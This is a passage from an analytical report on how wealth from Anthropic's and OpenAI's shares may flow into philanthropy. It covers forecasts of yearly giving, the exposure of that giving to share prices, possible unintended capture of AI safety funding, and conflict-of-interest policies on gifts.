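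Employees are more likely donors. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of their money will go to AI safety research and to organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. But safety groups are competing with many other causes. Fortune (2026) reports that a matching campaign for farm animal charities raised $2.3 million, and that the campaign's organisers also held dinners at AI companies. Charities working on extreme poverty are also preparing for large gifts, and at least one co-founder plans to donate to an American savings programme for children.

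### Forecasts of yearly giving

Several other estimates are based on Ransohoff's. She added the OpenAI Foundation's $220 billion, $90 billion from Anthropic's co-founders and $60 billion from its employees, and assumed that donors would want to spend 10% of the total each year, or $37 billion. If both companies doubled in value and donors spent 15%, the annual figure would be closer to $100 billion.

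| Forecast | Yearly giving | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ransohoff, lower figure | $37B | $370B in assets; 10% spent each year |
| Ransohoff, higher figure | About $100B | Valuations double; 15% spent each year |
| Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive | About $40B | Ransohoff's model |
| Center for Global Development (CGD) | $50B to $100B "over the next few years" | |

Berger's figure relies on Ransohoff's model, so it adds no independent support. In his interview with Smith, he gave the figure on the condition "if they spend as fast as Nan modeled", and said he had basically no idea how much would come through Coefficient. The range in CGD's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) lies within or above Ransohoff's. Forbes's estimate of roughly $300 billion, quoted in Fortune, is a total for several years, so it cannot be compared directly with the others.

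The listing allows a partial check of Ransohoff's numbers. She assumed that the co-founders owned 13% of Anthropic, but the $112 billion pledge implies a little over 9%. The pledge is still worth more than she expected, because the company listed at $1.5 trillion rather than the $900 billion she used. Her $60 billion for employees is close to the $66 billion that TechCrunch's figures give. With the newer figures and the Public Benefit Fund, which she did not know about, her method would give about $47 billion a year.

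The payout rate is a much weaker assumption. Ransohoff calls 10% conservative because foundations pay out 5% to 9% a year on average and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. But the OpenAI Foundation accounts for nearly 60% of her $370 billion. At 10% it would have to give $22 billion a year, far more than the $1 billion it has pledged. If it gave that $1 billion in one year and everyone else behaved as she assumes, the total would be $16 billion instead of $37 billion.

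Donor-advised funds may also be slower than their average payout rate suggests. American law requires private foundations to distribute at least 5% of their assets a year but sets no minimum for donor-advised funds, an omission criticised in a Fortune commentary (2026). The donor has already taken the tax relief, and the provider typically earns fees on money that stays in the account. The average can be high if some donors give quickly while many others give almost nothing.

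People disagree about how quickly donors from AI companies will give. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, expects them to give quickly because they can already see AI's effects, though he has a commercial reason to encourage them to open accounts. The historian Benjamin Soskis sees some reason to expect urgency, but notes how few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* predicts payout rates closer to the legal minimum than to the optimistic figures. A 5% payout from Ransohoff's $370 billion would be $18.5 billion a year.

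Ransohoff calls the $37 billion "intended" spending because donors may not find enough projects they like. For AI safety, the exact total matters less than the share donors give to it, which none of these forecasts estimates. Even 5% of $37 billion would be $1.85 billion a year, as much as Manifund expects all thirteen funders in its count to give in 2026.

### Exposure to share prices

The yearly giving G from a block of shares depends on the value of the company V, the proportion s that donors have set aside and the proportion p of it that they give each year:

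G = V × s × p

At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the Public Benefit Fund's 5% stake in Anthropic is worth $75 billion. Anthropic has not announced a payout rate, but if the fund paid out 5% a year, it would give $3.75 billion annually. If the share price then fell by 80%, the stake would be worth $15 billion and the same rate would yield $0.75 billion a year.

The fund could instead keep giving $3.75 billion a year. This would protect grantees at first, but each year it would use up a quarter of what the fund had left after the fall. Without a recovery, the fund would run out in four years and grantees would lose all its support at once.

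An 80% fall is hypothetical, but Anthropic's shares fell 26% in their first four trading days. They opened at about $111, 34% above the listing price, and closed at $81.91 on 24 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*. The co-founders' pledge lost almost $40 billion on paper.

Selling the shares early and investing the money elsewhere would remove most of this risk. An employee can do that once the restrictions end. The Public Benefit Fund would find it harder, because its stake of nearly 850 million shares is almost as large as the whole public offering, and selling it quickly would probably push down the price. Trading plans may also delay employees' sales, since someone whose plan sets a minimum price of $90 will sell nothing while the shares trade at $82.

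Having many donors gives little protection if they all own the same stock. The earlier measure of funder concentration would count a thousand Anthropic employees as a thousand separate sources, although one bad quarter could make all of them poorer. OpenAI's value would probably fall at the same time, since Anthropic's decline was part of a wider fall in technology shares. After the FTX losses, groups learned to look for several funders, but they would also need funders whose wealth comes from different industries.

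Stan describes independent scrutiny of AI as "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A fall in those valuations would be most dangerous if a serious accident or a strict new law caused it, because money for outside investigators would shrink just when they were most needed. But AI shares will probably be worth most if the technology advances fast, which would also give safety groups more to do. A donor who thinks rapid progress is the main danger could therefore reasonably keep some AI shares. That reasoning applies to future giving, however, and a group that has already promised salaries would still need the money if the shares fell.

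### Can donors favour some work without intending to?

Some critics within effective altruism fear a form of capture that nobody plans. They point out that the movement made AI safety a priority, which led some of its members to join AI companies that became extremely valuable. Employees of those companies now want to give to causes they believe in, through advisers and funds that people like them created, and some of the recipients assess the employees' own companies.

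The critics expect this money to favour work compatible with Anthropic's plans. To an Anthropic employee, a group that designs tests for the company's safety policy or finds ways to make Claude more reliable will seem sensible, while one that wants Anthropic to stop building better models may seem naive. If several hundred employees each make this judgement honestly, the second group will get much less money, even though nobody has told it what to say.

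The critics think working at an AI company strengthens the effect, because colleagues gradually influence what an employee considers good safety research. Companies may also hire people who already agree with them. Evidence of results could normally correct such a bias, but nobody can count prevented AI catastrophes, so donors rely on experts, many of whom come from the same community.

One objection to the charge of capture is that people always fund what they believe in. The critics answer that an organisation is captured once its funding makes it less able to publish findings that threaten the donor, even if it has never had such a finding. That definition is too broad to be very useful, because it covers nearly every organisation with a large donor, whether or not its work has changed. The situation they describe is better called a serious conflict of interest.

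There is some evidence for the conditions the argument requires. TechCrunch's estimates imply that the company will add about $2.30 to each dollar that employees give. If f is the proportion of pledged money that receives the three-to-one match, then

3f + (1 − f) = 2.3

so f is 0.65. About two thirds of the money would therefore come from longer-serving employees, who have had the most time to absorb the company's views. Donors may also rely on the same advisers. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who leads the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that relationships with philanthropic advisers were perhaps more important than the Anthropic employees he had met. And Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new money. Berger replied that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

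### Testing the selection argument

The critics predict that by about 2031, money from Anthropic shares will supply more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits. Over the same period, they expect organisations that have recommended binding limits on frontier AI to grow more slowly than average. They also expect METR to grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry.

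Anthropic money could reach the 40% share quite easily. If other funders keep giving $1.85 billion a year, it would take about $1.23 billion a year, which is 0.5% of everything the company and its people have pledged. But reaching that share would show only that the field depended on Anthropic stock, not that the donors had favoured agreeable work.

Slower growth among groups that want binding limits would be better evidence, though it could have other causes. Many of these groups lobby, so some donors cannot deduct gifts to them, and other groups may be less well run. Researchers would have to compare them with groups of the same legal form and similar size.

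The prediction about METR is the least useful because METR refuses money from employees of frontier developers. It could therefore grow more slowly than its competitors even if every Anthropic employee wanted to support it. So far it has raised plenty of money without such employees' donations.

The critics also say they would be proved wrong if more than half of the money came from outside the industry and organisations produced findings that led to binding limits on Anthropic. Their first prediction could still be true in that case, since Anthropic shares could supply 45% of the money and other sources 55%.

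Disagreement among Anthropic employees could weaken the effect, since some may support groups that want a pause. The variety of causes they support is less reassuring, because a donation to farm animal welfare does not fund anyone who might criticise Anthropic.

Gifts to a donor-advised fund are irrevocable once they are in the account, so a donor who dislikes a report cannot then take the money back for herself. An employee who leaves Anthropic can also keep recommending grants without the company's approval. But a safety group still has to persuade the donor to recommend a grant, and another the next year.

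Funding from other sources may also grow. Foundations with no special tie to AI companies, such as Hewlett and MacArthur, have begun to support work on AI safety and governance, and governments fund their own institutes. Berger expects plenty of room for other funders and does not think Coefficient will be overwhelmingly dominant. But to match $1.23 billion a year from Anthropic shares, the new outside funders would have to give about as much as Manifund forecasts that Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation will give together in 2026.

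### Too much money for too few policy groups

In *The Flood*, Leicht worries that employees of AI companies may soon want to spend heavily on American AI policy but find only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations in Washington, most of which use similar tactics. These donors may give the groups more than they can use well, which could provoke a political backlash, or decide not to give at all.

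Leicht's main example is the draft Great American AI Act, which offered stronger federal oversight in return for limits on state laws. He thinks a safety campaigner could reasonably have supported or opposed that bargain. Prominent safety groups firmly rejected it, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors. Leicht fears that other politicians who care about safety but hold unusual views will now keep quiet.

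The groups expect public concern to produce a better bill later, and they work with child safety groups and trade unions that would reject a deal on state laws in return for narrow rules on AI safety. Leicht does not call this strategy unreasonable, but he objects that nearly everyone has adopted it. He wants donors to support new groups that can work with different parts of both parties. He admits that he liked the draft, so he may overestimate what more varied advocacy would have achieved.

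This example also counts against a simple version of the selection argument. The industry has long wanted federal limits on state AI laws, but one of the groups best placed to receive AI employees' money campaigned against them. Donations from these employees may therefore make the movement too uniform without making it friendly to the industry.

The inflow may be slower and smaller than Leicht expects. Restrictions on selling shares spread it over much of 2027. Most of the matched money must go to charities, which cannot support candidates and may lobby only within limits. The Public Benefit Fund cannot fund politics, so political groups will depend mainly on what employees choose to give from their own proceeds. Even that could be a lot for a small field. If 1,000 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees gave $100,000 each, the total would be $100 million.

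### Rules on AI equity and gifts

Coefficient expects to invest in several AI and biosecurity companies over the coming years, although it will mostly continue to make grants. In October 2026 it announced that, by default, it and Good Ventures will donate all their equity in these companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets. The aim is to keep Coefficient's funding of AI policy free of any financial interest in the companies that such policy would affect. According to the malaria charity, as reported by Manifund, Coefficient plans to invest several hundred million dollars in this way by the end of 2027, but the shares' future value is uncertain.

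This is a substantial protection, because Coefficient can no longer increase its own wealth by supporting policies that favour those companies. But Coefficient also supports the same malaria charity with ordinary grants. It could therefore still benefit indirectly if the shares did well, by giving the charity less cash and using the savings elsewhere. Coefficient could prevent this by fixing its other grants to the charity in advance. The rule also applies only "by default", so Coefficient should publish any exceptions.

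The Against Malaria Foundation takes a risk by holding shares in young companies, but this is acceptable if it does not promise nets before it has sold the shares.

Moskovitz and Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, handled their stake similarly. A spokesperson told The New York Times that they had moved it to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The nonprofit's name is not public, so outsiders cannot tell who controls the shares or whether the proceeds will fund AI safety work. If they do, the grantees would still depend on Anthropic's share price. Jaan Tallinn has also invested in Anthropic, so his grantees may depend on its share price too.

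None of this covers money that other people earn from AI shares and give through Coefficient. An Anthropic employee who donates through it brings back the conflict the malaria rule is meant to remove. As Coefficient expands its advice to major donors, it could report how much of its AI funding comes from employees or investors of each frontier developer.

Astralis has a stricter policy on gifts. It accepts nothing from major AI companies, their employees, governments or political parties that are active in AI policy. A grantee that criticises Anthropic therefore need not fear that an Anthropic employee will stop supporting Astralis. The policy is also clear enough that a journalist who found a prohibited gift could show that Astralis had broken it. However, Manifund's description of the policy does not mention former employees or outside investors, who may own just as many shares.

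If Anthropic's employees become the field's main donors, organisations with strict rules against accepting their gifts will have to share what remains, and those that accept them may grow larger. That would produce the pattern the critics of selection predict, even if no donor had a preference. A strict policy therefore makes most sense for evaluators and for funders that specialise in oversight. A group that trains researchers needs one less, provided it discloses its donors and gets its money in cash before it hires anyone.
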